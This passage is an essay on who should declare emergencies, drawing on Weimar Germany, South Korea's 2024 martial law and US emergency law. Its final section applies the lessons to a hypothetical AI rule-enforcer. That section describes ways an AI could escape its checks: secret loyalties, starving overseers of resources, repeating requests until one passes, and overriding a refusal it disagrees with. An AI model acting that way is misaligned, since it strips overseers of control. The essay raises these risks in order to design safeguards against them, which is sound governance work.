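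Ferejohn and Pasquino also count France, because its parliament can impeach a president who oversteps Article 16. That reasoning seems weak, since impeachment lets parliament punish an abuse but gives it no say over the emergency itself. A French law of 1955 fits better. It lets the cabinet declare a lesser state of emergency, but only parliament can extend it beyond twelve days.

After the Paris attacks of November 2015, parliament extended the emergency under that statute six times, and it lasted almost two years. A government with a loyal majority can evidently get its powers renewed repeatedly. Another weakness of the legislative model is that a rule made under a temporary statute can remain in force after the statute expires, as the German decree on working hours did after the act of December 1923 expired.

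### What most constitutions do

Few countries have followed either Rome or West Germany. According to *The Architecture of Emergency Constitutions*, 59 per cent of constitutions with emergency rules let the head of state declare the emergency in 1950, and 81 per cent did by 2017. Most of the countries that became independent in the 1950s and 1960s gave their head of state this power. These figures overstate how many heads of state decide alone, because a monarch or a ceremonial president may simply sign what the cabinet has decided.

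In 1950, 44 per cent of these constitutions required another body to approve the declaration, and in 2017, 56 per cent did. The approving body is most often the lower or only house of parliament, but in about one case in seven it is the cabinet. Ministers who owe their jobs to the president are not much more of a check than Hindenburg's were. The legislature itself declares the emergency in only about a tenth of countries, up from 4 per cent in 1979.

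It is still rare for a constitution to protect expressly against dissolution, although the share that do rose from under 4 per cent in 1979 to 15 per cent in 2017. Over the same period, the share that limit an emergency to a set period and require the legislature to approve any extension rose by more percentage points, from just under 19 per cent to about 36 per cent.

The list of permitted reasons has grown. In 1950, 7 per cent of emergency constitutions mentioned natural disasters, and in 2017 almost 38 per cent did. Even in 2017, only about 8 per cent named an economic emergency, but a quarter mention "general danger", which could cover one much as "public safety and order" did for Brüning.

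Bjørnskov and Voigt combine these features in an index that runs from 0, for the tightest limits on the executive, to 1, for none. Democracies and autocracies both average 0.31. One possible reason is that drafters copy one another and dictators then ignore the limits they copied. If so, a count of clauses is only a rough measure of how well countries are protected, because it doesn't show which governments obey the clauses.

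### Ackerman's rising majorities

Ackerman wrote after the attacks of 11 September 2001, when he expected terrorists to strike the United States again every few years. He feared that frightened politicians would pass repressive laws after each attack and never repeal them, though he did not think the attacks could bring down the state, as an invasion might. He proposed a short emergency regime, chiefly to let the government detain suspects without the usual evidence. With every vote, the regime would become harder to prolong.

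1. The executive can act alone for one week if the legislature is in session, and for two weeks at most if it is not.
2. A simple majority can then keep the emergency going for two or three months.
3. The next two months require 60 per cent of the votes.
4. The two months after that require 70 per cent.
5. Every later extension requires 80 per cent.

The government would need 80 per cent after about six or seven months. Once an emergency lapsed, the majority needed for a new one would come back down on the same timetable. Ackerman argues that the prospect of these votes would also restrain the executive from the start, since it would soon need its opponents' support. Legislators who dislike the emergency could vote for it at first, when refusing might look weak, and vote against it later without embarrassment.

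He saw that the same pressure would tempt a government to hide its mistakes. Opposition parties would therefore hold most seats on the committees that oversee the emergency, and these committees would have immediate access to all documents. They would report to the legislature before each vote and hold an inquiry after the emergency ended.

Ackerman's model was South Africa, which he credited with the first rule of this kind. A simple majority there can approve an emergency for 21 days and then for up to three months, and any further extension needs 60 per cent. Ackerman thought 60 per cent too low, because the African National Congress had won 266 of the 400 seats in 1999 and could have renewed an emergency indefinitely without any other party. He also rejected Poland's limit of ninety days with a single sixty-day extension, arguing that a government will be tempted to break the law if the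 danger outlasts the deadline.

His scale would have stopped Brüning quickly. The majority that kept his economic decree in force in October 1931 was just under 59 per cent, enough for the first vote but not for the second. The scale would also have given great power to parties that wanted the republic to fail. The Nazis and Communists held almost 32 per cent of the seats in that Reichstag, so they could have ended any emergency at the 70 per cent stage on their own.

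Ackerman assumes that the minority wants its ordinary liberties back. If a large minority instead hopes to benefit from disorder, high thresholds are safe only if parliament still has a majority that can pass ordinary laws once the emergency lapses. Germany had no such majority after July 1932.

### The reply by Tribe and Gudridge

Tribe and Gudridge (2004), in *The Anti-Emergency Constitution*, doubt that rising majorities would keep emergencies rare or short, since one could easily last hundreds of days. They think six-month emergencies would take up a very large part of the time if attacks came every five years or so, as Ackerman expected. The share would be about a tenth, which is less than they suggest but still a lot for an exception.

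They also think that politicians would find it hard not to use the new powers. If terrorists killed a dozen people in a shopping mall, few legislators would want to tell the victims' families that the attack was too small to count as an emergency. Ackerman's thresholds help least here, because they are lowest in the first weeks, when fear is greatest.

They criticize the repeated votes most directly. Drawing on the legal scholar Cass Sunstein, they argue that people often suppress their doubts when everyone around them seems to agree, and that groups of like-minded people tend to move towards more extreme positions. Repeated deliberation and supermajority rules can make this worse, so each vote might push waverers into the majority instead of freeing them to leave it. They concede that nobody can know in advance whether this will happen.

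Weimar gives Tribe and Gudridge's theory little support. The majorities that kept Brüning's decrees in force between December 1930 and early 1932 stayed between 53 and 59 per cent, with no sign of a growing rush to support them. But those deputies mostly followed their parties and were not voting in the days after an attack. The French National Assembly's vote of 551 to 6 to extend the emergency in November 2015 is closer to what Tribe and Gudridge feared.

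They find a further problem in defining the powers. Powers listed in a statute in advance may not suit the crisis, but without such a list legislators must weigh liberty against security in the panic after an attack, when they are least fit to do it. Germany had the second problem for fourteen years because the Reichstag never passed the statute promised in paragraph 5 of Article 48.

Tribe and Gudridge would rather keep ordinary constitutional law in force during an emergency and let judges adapt it, as American courts did during the Cold War. Ackerman has little faith in this, because the Supreme Court upheld the wartime removal of Japanese Americans in 1944 and did not formally overrule the decision afterwards. Tribe and Gudridge reply that his scheme needs judges too, to stop torture, protect a detainee's right to a lawyer and free people once the emergency has lapsed. Judges would have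 little to go on in hard cases if the usual law of rights no longer applied.

This criticism is fair to how Ackerman treats rights during an emergency, but less fair to how he would end one. Courts are reluctant to tell a government that a danger is over, and the judges at Leipzig in 1932 avoided even saying whether they could examine the question. Under Ackerman's rule, they would only have had to check whether parliament had voted to extend the emergency, and by what majority.

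## Two recent tests of a legislature's power to end an emergency: South Korea and the United States

South Korea and the United States both let the president declare an emergency and then use the extra powers, as Weimar Germany did. Both give the legislature the power to end it. South Korea's National Assembly used that power in December 2024, about two and a half hours after President Yoon Suk Yeol declared martial law. The US Congress voted twice in 2019 to end an emergency that President Donald Trump had declared, and he vetoed both resolutions.

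### The South Korean rule on martial law

Article 77 of the *Constitution of the Republic of Korea* (Korea Legislation Research Institute) lets the president proclaim martial law when he needs troops to keep order "in time of war, armed conflict or similar national emergency". Under the more severe of the two grades of martial law, the government can take special measures affecting warrants, free speech, the press, assembly, association, and the powers of the executive and the courts, but the article does not list the powers of the National Assembly. The president must notify the Assembly without delay, and if a majority of all its members asks him to lift martial law, he "shall comply".

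In 2024 that majority was 151 of 300, so a deputy's absence was in effect a vote for the president. The Reichstag needed only a majority of those voting. But a South Korean president cannot dissolve the Assembly, whose members serve fixed four-year terms. A deputy can therefore vote to lift martial law without risking an early election, the main fear that kept the Social Democrats from annulling Brüning's decrees.

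The cabinet, called the State Council, must also deliberate on a declaration, and the prime minister and the ministers concerned must countersign it. Under a stricter rule in Article 76, economic emergency orders lapse at once if the Assembly does not approve them, and the statutes they changed come back into force. Martial law, like a Weimar decree, continues until the legislature demands its end.

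Nobody had tested these rules before Yoon declared martial law. According to the Library of Congress (2024), the previous martial law was in 1980, seven years before the present constitution.

### The night of 3 to 4 December 2024

Yoon, a conservative, faced an Assembly in which the opposition had won a landslide that April. The opposition was cutting his budget and had repeatedly moved to impeach his officials. At 10:28 p.m. on 3 December he declared martial law on television, saying he had to crack down on "anti-state forces" colluding with North Korea. A military proclamation, effective from 11 p.m., banned all activity by the Assembly, local councils and political parties and put the media under military control.

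Deputies and thousands of citizens hurried to the Assembly, where about 1,900 police blocked the entrances, according to I-CONnect, a blog on constitutional law. Some deputies, including the speaker, Woo Won-shik, climbed over the fence. At 11:48 helicopters landed special forces on the lawn. Citizens got in the soldiers' way, and parliamentary staff barricaded the doors and windows, but the soldiers broke in through second-floor windows at 12:34 (times from Yun, 2024, *2024 Martial Law in South Korea*).

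One minute later the speaker took the chair. He opened the sitting at 12:47 and put the resolution to a vote at one o'clock, and by 1:02 all 190 members present had voted for it. (Other timelines, such as Ahram Online's *24 hours of chaos*, differ by a minute or two.) The soldiers soon began to leave the building. At 4:27, after the speaker had asked him a second time, Yoon announced on television that he would lift martial law, and the cabinet confirmed it. Martial law had lasted about six hours, more than half of them after the vote.

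### What the outcome owed to the rule and what to conduct

The rule gave the deputies a definite task, which was to get 151 of them into one room. Yun explains that they rushed there because they believed a majority vote would end martial law and that nothing else would. The rule also left Yoon no lawful way to stop them. He could not hand over a dissolution order, as Papen had in September 1932, so he had to use soldiers and police.

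President Yoon Suk Yeol tried to stop the vote. The Constitutional Court found that he had told commanders to "break down the door and pull out those inside" because there were not yet enough deputies for a vote. He also phoned the national police chief six times. If the police had kept out forty of the 190 deputies who got in, or the soldiers had reached the chamber in the 28 minutes between breaking in and the vote, the Assembly could not have used its right to end martial law.

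They failed because of how people acted. The ruling, available in English in The Asia Business Daily's *Full Text of Constitutional Court Ruling*, attributes the quick vote to citizens' resistance and to soldiers and police who carried out their duties passively. I-CONnect's *The Professional Duty to Resist Unlawful Orders* gives examples. Hong Jang-won, the deputy head of the intelligence service, ignored Yoon's order by phone to help with arrests. Lieutenant Colonel Kim Hyung-ki did little to carry out his orders to drag out the lawmakers and disperse the crowd, and no soldier fired at a citizen.

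The effect of the rule is hard to separate completely from the soldiers' conduct, because the vote also influenced the soldiers. According to the Council on Foreign Relations, they backed down when legislators told them the result. An officer who disliked his orders now had a lawful reason to stop obeying them. But the vote can explain only the withdrawal, because the officers who held back before one o'clock did so while martial law was formally in force.

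Yoon's obedience is weaker evidence for the rule than it looks. He waited almost three and a half hours to comply, and by then the troops had left the deputies in control of the chamber. Nobody knows what he would have done if the army had been willing to continue. There was the same doubt about General Seeckt in the winter of 1923.

The checks on declaring martial law did not delay Yoon. He called eleven cabinet members to his office shortly before the broadcast, and several of them, including Prime Minister Han Duck-soo, testified that he simply informed them of his decision. The soldiers set out even though neither Han nor the other ministers had signed the declaration.

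In 2026, six parties proposed a constitutional amendment under which martial law would lapse unless the Assembly approved it within 48 hours. The conservative People Power Party first boycotted the vote and then threatened to filibuster the bill, and the speaker dropped it on 8 May (The Straits Times, *South Korea Parliament drops constitutional amendment vote tied to martial law*). In November his successor, Cho Jeong-sik, announced a new attempt to revise the constitution (Park, 2026, *National Assembly to lead constitutional revision, speaker says*).

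The 48-hour rule would have changed Yoon's incentives. In 2024, he stood to gain from every deputy who could not enter the Assembly. Under the amendment, he would have needed a majority to enter and approve martial law before the deadline, so blocking the doors would have worked against him. The rule's weakness is that martial law could lapse during a real invasion because the Assembly could not meet. West Germany created its joint committee for that situation.

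### The removal and the trials of President Yoon

A first attempt to impeach Yoon failed on 7 December because too few deputies took part. The second passed a week later with the required two-thirds majority and suspended him from office. On 4 April 2025 the Constitutional Court removed him by a unanimous vote of its eight sitting justices.

Yoon argued that declaring martial law was a political decision that no court could review, and that he had only meant to warn the public about the opposition. The justices rejected both arguments and examined whether there had been an emergency. They went through his reasons one by one:

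- The opposition had brought 22 impeachment motions during his presidency, but only two proceedings were still open on 3 December.
- None of the laws he objected to had taken effect, because he had sent them back or not yet promulgated them.
- Only a committee had passed the budget cuts, and they concerned the following year.
- Suspicions of election fraud did not amount to a crisis.

Even if the Assembly had abused its powers, they added, Yoon could have used his veto or waited for the court's rulings on the impeachments. In *South Korea's Presidential Impeachment Decision Is Worth Reading*, Hong, a South Korean judge, stresses the decision's general test, which requires an actual crisis that the police cannot manage alone. A president's own sense of crisis is not enough.

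The judges at Leipzig avoided this kind of review in 1932. But the South Korean court had a much easier case, because Seoul was quiet on the evening of 3 December, whereas there had been fighting in Prussia's streets. The court also ruled four months after martial law had ended, so it did not have to order soldiers back to barracks. Its decision does not show that judges would rule against a president while fighting was going on in the streets.

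The criminal courts have since tried Yoon in several cases. On 19 February 2026 a Seoul court sentenced him to life in prison for leading an insurrection, one of only two crimes for which prosecutors can charge a sitting president. *Former South Korean President Yoon Suk Yeol handed life sentence* (Regan, Seo and Bae, 2026) reports that the presiding judge inferred from the wording of the proclamation and the attempted arrests that Yoon had wanted to paralyse the Assembly for a considerable time. His defence minister, Kim Yong-hyun, received a 30-year sentence. According to The Korea Times' *Appeals court to rule on ex-President Yoon's martial law case* (2026), the verdict on Yoon's appeal is due on 26 January 2027, and prosecutors have again asked for the death penalty.

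On 9 July 2026 South Korea's Supreme Court made one of Yoon's prison sentences final. It upheld seven years for denying ministers their right to deliberate, falsifying the official proclamation to hide this, and using his guards to resist arrest, according to the Los Angeles Times' *South Korea's Supreme Court upholds prison sentence for Yoon* (2026). The Korea Times' *Ex-President Yoon acquitted of perjury in appellate trial* (2026) reports that in September an appeals court acquitted him of perjury because it believed he had intended to hold a cabinet meeting, probably to meet the minimum requirements for a declaration. The two rulings are compatible, since a president can plan a meeting to satisfy a formal requirement without wanting to hear the ministers' views.

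In another case, an appeals court on 4 December 2026 reduced Yoon's sentence from 30 years to 23 for sending drones into North Korea to provoke it and so create a pretext for martial law (The Korea Times, *Ex-President Yoon gets reduced 23-year term over NK drone incursion charges*, 2026). His lawyers say the flights were a response to the thousands of balloons carrying rubbish that the North had sent over the border. The judges at Leipzig had dismissed a comparable accusation against Papen's government as irrelevant, but the Seoul court treated Yoon's conduct as a serious crime.

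Ministers have gone to prison too. ABC Color's *Un tribunal reduce la condena al exministro de Justicia surcoreano* (2026) gives Han's sentence as 15 years, and reports that an appeals court reduced the former justice minister's 25-year sentence but upheld his conviction for taking part. The court reasoned that a man with his career must have known that martial law was unconstitutional. These sentences will give a future minister who faces the same request a much better reason to refuse than Papen's ministers had.

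### How Congress lost its simple majority

American presidents had declared emergencies for decades before Congress set general rules for them. In 1973 a Senate committee found that four declarations were still in force, the oldest from 1933, and that some 470 statutory provisions gave the president extra powers in an emergency. Congress responded with the National Emergencies Act of 1976. The act does not define an emergency, but it requires a president who declares one to notify Congress and name the statutes he means to use. The emergency ends after a year unless he renews it by publishing a notice.

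Congress kept the right to end an emergency by concurrent resolution, which needs a simple majority in each house and does not go to the president. This was similar to the Reichstag's power under paragraph 3 of Article 48, except that two chambers had to agree and the president could not dissolve either of them.

A 1983 Supreme Court ruling in an immigration case undid Congress's power to end an emergency by concurrent resolution. A statute let the attorney general cancel a deportation, but either house of Congress could overrule him. The House of Representatives overruled him in the case of Jagdish Chadha, a former student who had overstayed his visa. In *INS v. Chadha* the Court held by seven votes to two that Congress can change people's legal rights only by passing a bill through both houses and giving the president the chance to veto it. A concurrent resolution ending an emergency passes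 both houses but does not go to the president, so it was invalid by the same reasoning.

Justice Byron White, dissenting, pointed out that nearly 200 statutes contained such a veto. He thought Congress would have to choose between writing hopelessly detailed laws and giving power away without controlling how it was used. For emergencies he was largely right. In 1985 Congress amended the act to require a joint resolution, which the president can veto. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of both houses, so a president can keep an emergency going with the support of 34 of the 100 senators.

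Neither house of Congress voted on ending an emergency until 2019. That February, after Congress had refused Trump most of the money he wanted for a wall on the Mexican border, he declared an emergency there to use military construction funds. The House voted to end it by 245 to 182 and the Senate by 59 to 41. Twelve senators from Trump's party voted in favour. He vetoed the resolution, and the House fell 38 votes short of overriding him. Both houses passed another resolution in September, but he vetoed that too and Congress did not override him. President Joe Biden ended the emergency on his first day in office in 2021.

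The dispute was over spending that the legislature had just refused, much like Brüning's in July 1930. The Reichstag's annulment took legal effect for a few days, but the American votes had no legal effect, even though they passed by larger majorities.

Congress can still end an emergency that the president no longer wants to defend. In April 2023, Biden signed a joint resolution ending the Covid-19 emergency a month before he had planned to end it.

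### The tariffs of 2025

The International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977 (IEEPA) gives the president powers over foreign transactions once he has declared an emergency over an "unusual and extraordinary" foreign threat. In 2025 Trump declared one emergency over drug trafficking and another over trade deficits, and imposed tariffs in response to each. The American Society of International Law lists rates of up to 25 per cent on goods from Canada and Mexico, up to 145 per cent on some Chinese goods, and a baseline of 10 per cent for every trading partner.

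Congress had even less influence than in 2019. The National Emergencies Act sets short deadlines, in calendar days, so that a committee cannot block a resolution to end an emergency by failing to act on it. In March 2025 the House majority adopted a rule that the remaining days of that year's session would not count as calendar days for resolutions on the drug emergencies. In April the Senate voted 51 to 48 to end the emergency behind the Canadian tariffs, but the House did not take up the resolution that year. The House majority did not want to use its power, as had often happened in the Reichstag.

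Importers went to court instead. On 20 February 2026 the Supreme Court held in *Learning Resources v. Trump*, by six votes to three, that IEEPA does not authorise tariffs. TechNews' *Supreme Court overturns Trump IEEPA tariffs* reports that Chief Justice John Roberts wrote the opinion and that two Trump appointees joined the majority. The statute lets the president "regulate" imports, but the Court reasoned, according to Paul, Weiss' *Supreme Court Holds That IEEPA Does Not Authorize Tariffs*, that a power to regulate does not necessarily include the power to tax, which the constitution gives to Congress.

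The Court thus reviewed the scope of the power without deciding whether the emergencies existed. Faegre Drinker's *Supreme Court Decides Learning Resources, Inc., et al., v. Trump* (2026) quotes the opinion's statement that Trump declared an emergency "as to both" threats, but the result did not depend on whether he was right to do so. There was reason for doubt, because the government itself called the trade deficits "large and persistent", which suggests that they were not unusual.

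Judges have a stronger basis for reviewing a measure's scope than the emergency itself, because they can compare the measure with a legal text and need not second-guess the president about a danger. But a ruling on scope leaves the emergency in force. Leadership Now Project's *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump* gives the example of a separate emergency, over Cuba, under which Trump had imposed tariffs on countries that sent Cuba oil. After the ruling, he signed an order that dropped these tariffs but kept the emergency, so he could still use the other powers in IEEPA.

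On the day of the ruling, Trump also announced a new global tariff under a 1974 trade law. That law caps the surcharge at 15 per cent and ends it after 150 days unless Congress extends it. Congress can therefore stop such a tariff by letting it expire, without needing a two-thirds vote in both houses.

### The same votes under each rule

The table compares the three rules by applying each to the same votes. It leaves out the Reichsrat and treats every legislature as a single chamber.

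| Vote to end | Weimar: majority of votes cast, but the president can dissolve | South Korea: majority of all members, no dissolution | United States since 1985: two-thirds of votes cast to defeat a veto, no dissolution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reichstag, July 1930: 236 to 221 | Annulled, then dissolved and reissued | Ten votes short | Far short |
| Reichstag, September 1932: 512 to 42 | No effect, because Papen had already delivered the dissolution order | Passes | Passes |
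| National Assembly, December 2024: 190 to 0 | Passes, unless Yoon dissolves the Assembly first | Passed | Passes |
| US Senate, March 2019: 59 to 41 | Passes, unless Trump dissolves it first | Passes | Vetoed |

The first row shows, surprisingly, that the South Korean rule would have saved Brüning's decrees. But 34 deputies did not vote that day, and some of them might have come if absence had counted in the government's favor. Others might have voted differently if they had had no dissolution to fear.

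Of the three rules, the American one makes it hardest for the legislature to end an emergency. Under Ackerman's proposal, the president would have to win rising majorities to prolong an emergency, whereas American law makes his opponents find the votes to end it. The Weimar rule required the fewest votes, but the president's power to dissolve the Reichstag made those votes largely ineffective.

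## Who should declare an emergency for an AI system that enforces shared rules

An AI enforcer is a hypothetical AI system with authority to enforce a small set of shared rules among people who hold different values. The rules might forbid attacking other communities and making weapons that can kill millions, while leaving religion, politics and family life to each community. In normal times the enforcer would have limited powers, such as inspecting laboratories and stopping dangerous shipments. An emergency clause would temporarily give it further powers, perhaps to search homes without a judge's order or shut down computer networks. If the enforcer alone could decide when the clause applied, it could interfere in matters the communities had kept for themselves, much as Brüning's government used an article about public safety to set taxes and budgets.

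The usual argument for an AI system that enforces shared rules is that some future technology may let a few people cause a catastrophe. Punishing them afterwards would not help, and a single government that failed to police its territory could endanger everyone else. People who accept this argument will probably want an emergency clause, because nobody can list every danger in advance.

### Existing proposals and analyses

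Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), an essay on how choices made this century could shape the far future, describes a system much like this one, drawing on work by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman about how advanced AI could make a set of values last indefinitely. A dominant government or alliance would train an artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly an AI as capable as people across most tasks, to make enforcing a constitution its goal. The government would then either let the AGI run the country or design all police and military robots to obey the constitution, consult the AGI in disputes, and stop anyone from building disloyal robots. It would store copies of the AGI in several places, and could reload the original to check that later versions still had the same goals. Two countries could enforce a treaty this way if each could verify the other's machines.

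Forethought expects some of these treaties to benefit both sides, but it is mainly interested in how permanent such arrangements could be. A badly written emergency clause would do much more harm if it were permanent. If an enforcer were trained to preserve the original text, it could preserve a gap like the one left by the missing statute on Article 48 for as long as the enforcer ran.

Rost (2026), in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, examines a more limited system, one far more capable than any human institution but with a single defined task, such as checking compliance with treaties. Human institutions would keep all other powers, could suspend or dissolve the system's role, and would have to reauthorise it at intervals. Rost does not claim that this arrangement is feasible or desirable, and finds that it fails four of six tests even if the system honestly tries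 to do its job. One problem is that the system's task would grow, because in a pandemic or a military crisis people would press it to act beyond its mandate and, if it succeeded, would probably approve the step afterwards. Rost proposes writing crisis protocols in advance, and an emergency clause is one such protocol.

Lawyers have asked whether AI systems would obey the law. *Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) warns that AI agents as good at computer work as human experts could threaten life, liberty and the rule of law if they were willing to act illegally. *AI Agents Must Follow the Law* (O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan, 2025) argues that governments should verify that such agents obey the law, even when instructed not to, before entrusting them with government power. Other work on the idea includes *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Winter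 and colleagues, 2026). A critic, Hernandez Delgado (2025), summarises the idea in *The Law-Following AI Framework* as placing legal compliance above an agent's other design goals.

How much an AI police force that obeys the law would help in an emergency depends on the emergency law. The Reichstag Fire Decree was formally valid, so such a force would have held Communists without trial in March 1933. It would have done better in Seoul in December 2024, because President Yoon's order to pull deputies out of the National Assembly was unlawful even under martial law.

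The emergency clause described next is an inference from the historical cases, and none of these writers proposed it. It shares some features with Rost's system, such as the need for renewal.

### An emergency clause for the enforcer

Whoever wields emergency powers should not also declare the emergency, but with an AI system it may be unclear who that is. *Automatic Authorities* (Lazar, 2024) argues that if the people who design or deploy a system effectively control it, they hold the power and the system is their tool. If the system acts on what it has learned, at a speed and scale they cannot control, it may hold the power itself. An enforcer could change from a tool into a holder of power without anyone noticing, so the declarer has to be independent of both the enforcer and whoever runs it. *The Digital Gorilla* (Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet, 2026) goes further and would treat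 some AI systems as a fourth actor in society, alongside people, the state and enterprises, with checks among all four, though it does not claim that such systems are persons.

The declarer also needs its own investigators, which Hindenburg lacked when he signed the Reichstag Fire Decree. Good evidence that the danger is real would still not be enough, since the street fighting that Papen cited in July 1932 was real. The declarer should also ask whether the enforcer helped cause the danger and could end it by reversing its own actions. Papen's government had lifted the ban on the SA and could have restored it.

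Once the declarer has agreed, the enforcer may use only the powers on a closed list. The clause should contain no general phrase like "necessary measures", which left the limits of Article 48's own list in dispute. The list should exclude acts such as changing the shared rules, making permanent ones, or retraining, copying or enlarging the enforcer. The actions it allows should be as easy to undo as possible. For example, the enforcer could seal a laboratory but not demolish it, because ending a measure does not undo its effects, as Hensel warned in 1930.

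Emergency powers should end on a fixed date unless the body that declared the emergency renews them, and any measures taken under them should end at the same time. The Reichstag Fire Decree had no end date, and Chancellor Marx's decree on working hours stayed in force after the enabling act that authorized it had expired. Automatic expiry would also give the enforcer a reason to help the declaring body meet, since only that body could renew the powers. In South Korea in 2024, President Yoon had a reason to stop the National Assembly from meeting, because it could vote to end martial law.

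A separate body, the reviewer, should be able to examine both the declaration and the measures while the emergency lasts. In the Prussian case, the court ruled only after Papen had replaced many of the officials. The reviewer needs a written definition of an emergency, like the one that let South Korea's Constitutional Court examine Yoon's reasons one by one. Its orders must also take effect without the enforcer's help, whereas in Weimar the president carried out judgments against himself. Designers could lock the emergency powers behind digital keys that the declarer issues, that the reviewer can cancel, and that expire on their own.

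Finally, the enforcer must not be able to appoint or disband the declarer or the reviewer, or cut off their resources. Hindenburg's powers to replace the chancellor and dissolve the Reichstag weakened both checks on his decrees. An AI enforcer could weaken a council less visibly, by cutting off its money, electricity, messages or data, or by sending it more material than it could read in time. Both bodies therefore need their own budgets, buildings and communications, and the enforcer's list of powers should include none over their members.

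### A numerical example

The value of a declarer depends heavily on whether it has its own evidence. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a real emergency occurs in 5 months out of 1,000 (about 83 years). The enforcer detects 95 per cent of real emergencies and raises a false alarm in 5 per cent of the other months.

A false-alarm rate of 5 per cent produces about 50 false alarms in 995 ordinary months. Because real emergencies are so rare, an enforcer that declared emergencies alone would be wrong in more than nine out of ten declarations, even though it correctly judges 95 per cent of both ordinary and emergency months.

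In this example, a declarer that uses its own evidence to check each alarm would confirm 90 per cent of the real ones and 10 per cent of the false ones. A declarer that relies on the enforcer's evidence would also confirm 90 per cent of the real alarms, but it would confirm 80 per cent of the false ones.

| Invented figures for 1,000 months | Real emergencies declared | Real emergencies missed | False emergencies declared |
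|---|---|---|---|
| Enforcer alone | 4.75 | 0.25 | 49.75 |
| Declarer with its own evidence | 4.28 | 0.72 | 4.98 |
| Declarer relying on the enforcer's evidence | 4.28 | 0.72 | 39.80 |

The independent declarer removes about 45 false emergencies, while the dependent declarer removes only 10. Each misses about 0.5 more real emergencies. Hindenburg was a dependent declarer in February 1933.

The independent declarer prevents 44.8 false emergencies but also blocks 0.475 real ones, so it does more good than harm as long as missing a real emergency is less than about 94 times as bad as declaring a false one. The limit for the dependent declarer is about 21 times. If the emergency is an engineered plague, missing it could easily be thousands of times worse than a month of needless searches, and then neither declarer would do more good than harm. This is a serious problem for any rule that makes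 the enforcer wait, and the main reason to let the enforcer act briefly before the declarer has decided.

The example also assumes that the enforcer's mistakes are honest and that its false-alarm rate is fixed. If the enforcer or its operators gained from emergencies, it might raise many more alarms or cause the dangers itself. The case for an independent declarer in the example would then be stronger, provided the declarer could recognise a danger that the enforcer had caused.

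Keeping the declarer's evidence independent might be hard in practice. Rost argues that checks which normally fail separately tend to fail together once a system is much more capable than its overseers. A central bank may explain itself badly, but legislators can still hold it to account because they can judge whether inflation is on target and replace its leaders. If overseers cannot judge an AI system's performance by themselves, openness, questioning and sanctions all lose their value at once. In the example, the case in the second row of the table would then become the case in the third.

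### Speed

A cyberattack or an attack with a new disease could do its worst damage before any council had met. Mark and Scher (2025) warn in *Governing AI R&D* that administrative procedures may be too slow for AI. They also point out that governments tend to act only after a catastrophe. For example, the United States created the Federal Aviation Administration in response to a 1956 mid-air collision over the Grand Canyon.

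The usual constitutional answer is a short provisional power, like the twelve days in France's 1955 law or the week or two in Ackerman's proposal. The enforcer could likewise act at once, tell the declarer what it was doing and why, and lose the powers after, say, two days unless the declarer confirmed the emergency. If it did this at every false alarm in the example, it would hold provisional powers needlessly for about 100 days in 83 years, compared with about 50 months if it declared month-long emergencies alone.

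Papen needed weeks to replace the officials who ran Prussia, but an AI system might change thousands of passwords, accounts and work orders in an hour. The provisional power therefore has to be narrow as well as limited to two days. It should cover only acts that the enforcer can reverse, and the enforcer should not be able to use it twice on the same facts.

The declarer could also use its own AI systems to examine the evidence within minutes, but they would only help if they came from a different source than the enforcer. A copy of the enforcer would probably repeat its mistakes, and consulting it would give the public the false impression that somebody had checked the evidence.

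### A declarer that wrongly refuses

A provisional power does not help with real emergencies that the declarer sees and wrongly rejects, which average half an emergency in the example. The enforcer would keep its ordinary powers, which might be enough to contain some dangers. For others, the clause could use grades, as Erwin Jacobi proposed at Jena in 1924. The declarer would approve light measures readily and severe ones only on strong evidence. Suppose it confirmed 99 per cent of real alarms and 30 per cent of false ones when the enforcer asked only for light measures. It would approve about 15 false emergencies, three times as many as before, but wrongly refuse a real one only about once in 20,000 months.

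The enforcer could also ask again, which is reasonable if it has found something new. But an unlimited right to repeat a request would defeat the purpose of having a declarer. If each request on a false alarm had an independent 10 per cent chance of success, at least one of ten requests would succeed 65 per cent of the time, and about 32 of the 50 false alarms would get through. A second request should therefore need new evidence, and the reviewer could decide whether it is new.

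The enforcer should not be able to override a refusal to declare an emergency, even in an extreme case, because it would then also decide which cases were extreme, and the declarer would matter only when little was at stake. An AI system with the goal of protecting a constitution could conclude that the goal justified breaking a rule, as Papen's supporters argued about the election deadline in 1932. O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan's test of whether an agent obeys the law when told not to should therefore include cases in which nobody gives the agent an illegal order but its own assessment favours breaking the rules.

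A community might vote against declaring an emergency because it wants the shared rules to fail, much as the Nazis and Communists in the Reichstag could expect to gain from disorder. If a small minority could block light measures, it could make the enforcer useless. A simple majority seems right for light measures, with a larger majority for the most severe powers, where a wrongful declaration would do more damage.

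The clause cannot rule out a refusal that leads to many deaths. People who think this is likely enough will prefer to let the enforcer decide when there is an emergency, and they may be right if its false alarms are both rare and harmless. The historical cases give little reason to expect false alarms to be harmless. Emergency powers did lasting damage in Prussia even though the court described them as temporary.

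### Capture of both bodies

Separate bodies are no protection if the same people control them. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025), in *AI-enabled coups*, describe how senior officials in a government or an AI project could gain exclusive access to superhuman abilities in weapons development, strategy, persuasion and hacking, and use them to build up power until they could stage a coup. An AI system could also be secretly loyal to a particular person or group. If the enforcer and the declarer's own AI were both secretly loyal to the same person or group, they would confirm each other's reports and every formal step would look correct.

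Davidson and colleagues recommend that AI projects enforce rules against misuse, audit their systems for secret loyalties and share their most advanced systems with several parties. They also want governments to buy AI for critical purposes from more than one independent supplier. The declarer and the reviewer should likewise use different suppliers from the enforcer's, so that a single secret loyalty is less likely to affect all three. Suppliers that copy each other's methods may still have the same faults.

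The human members need similar separation. Different communities could choose them on different dates, so that no single election or appointment fills a whole body. None of these measures would withstand open force like that surrounding the vote on the Enabling Act.

The enforcer could reject a grant of extra powers when there are signs that the members were coerced, but it would have to obey any vote to take those powers away. If it had to accept every vote that was correct in form, whoever intimidated the members would control it. But if it could ignore any vote it considered improper, it could free itself from every check, as Göring tried to do when he declared the dissolution of September 1932 void. Under this rule, an attacker could still force the members to end a real emergency. The enforcer would then keep its ordinary powers, which is a smaller loss than letting an attacker control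 an enforcer with unlimited powers.

### How an AI enforcer differs from a president

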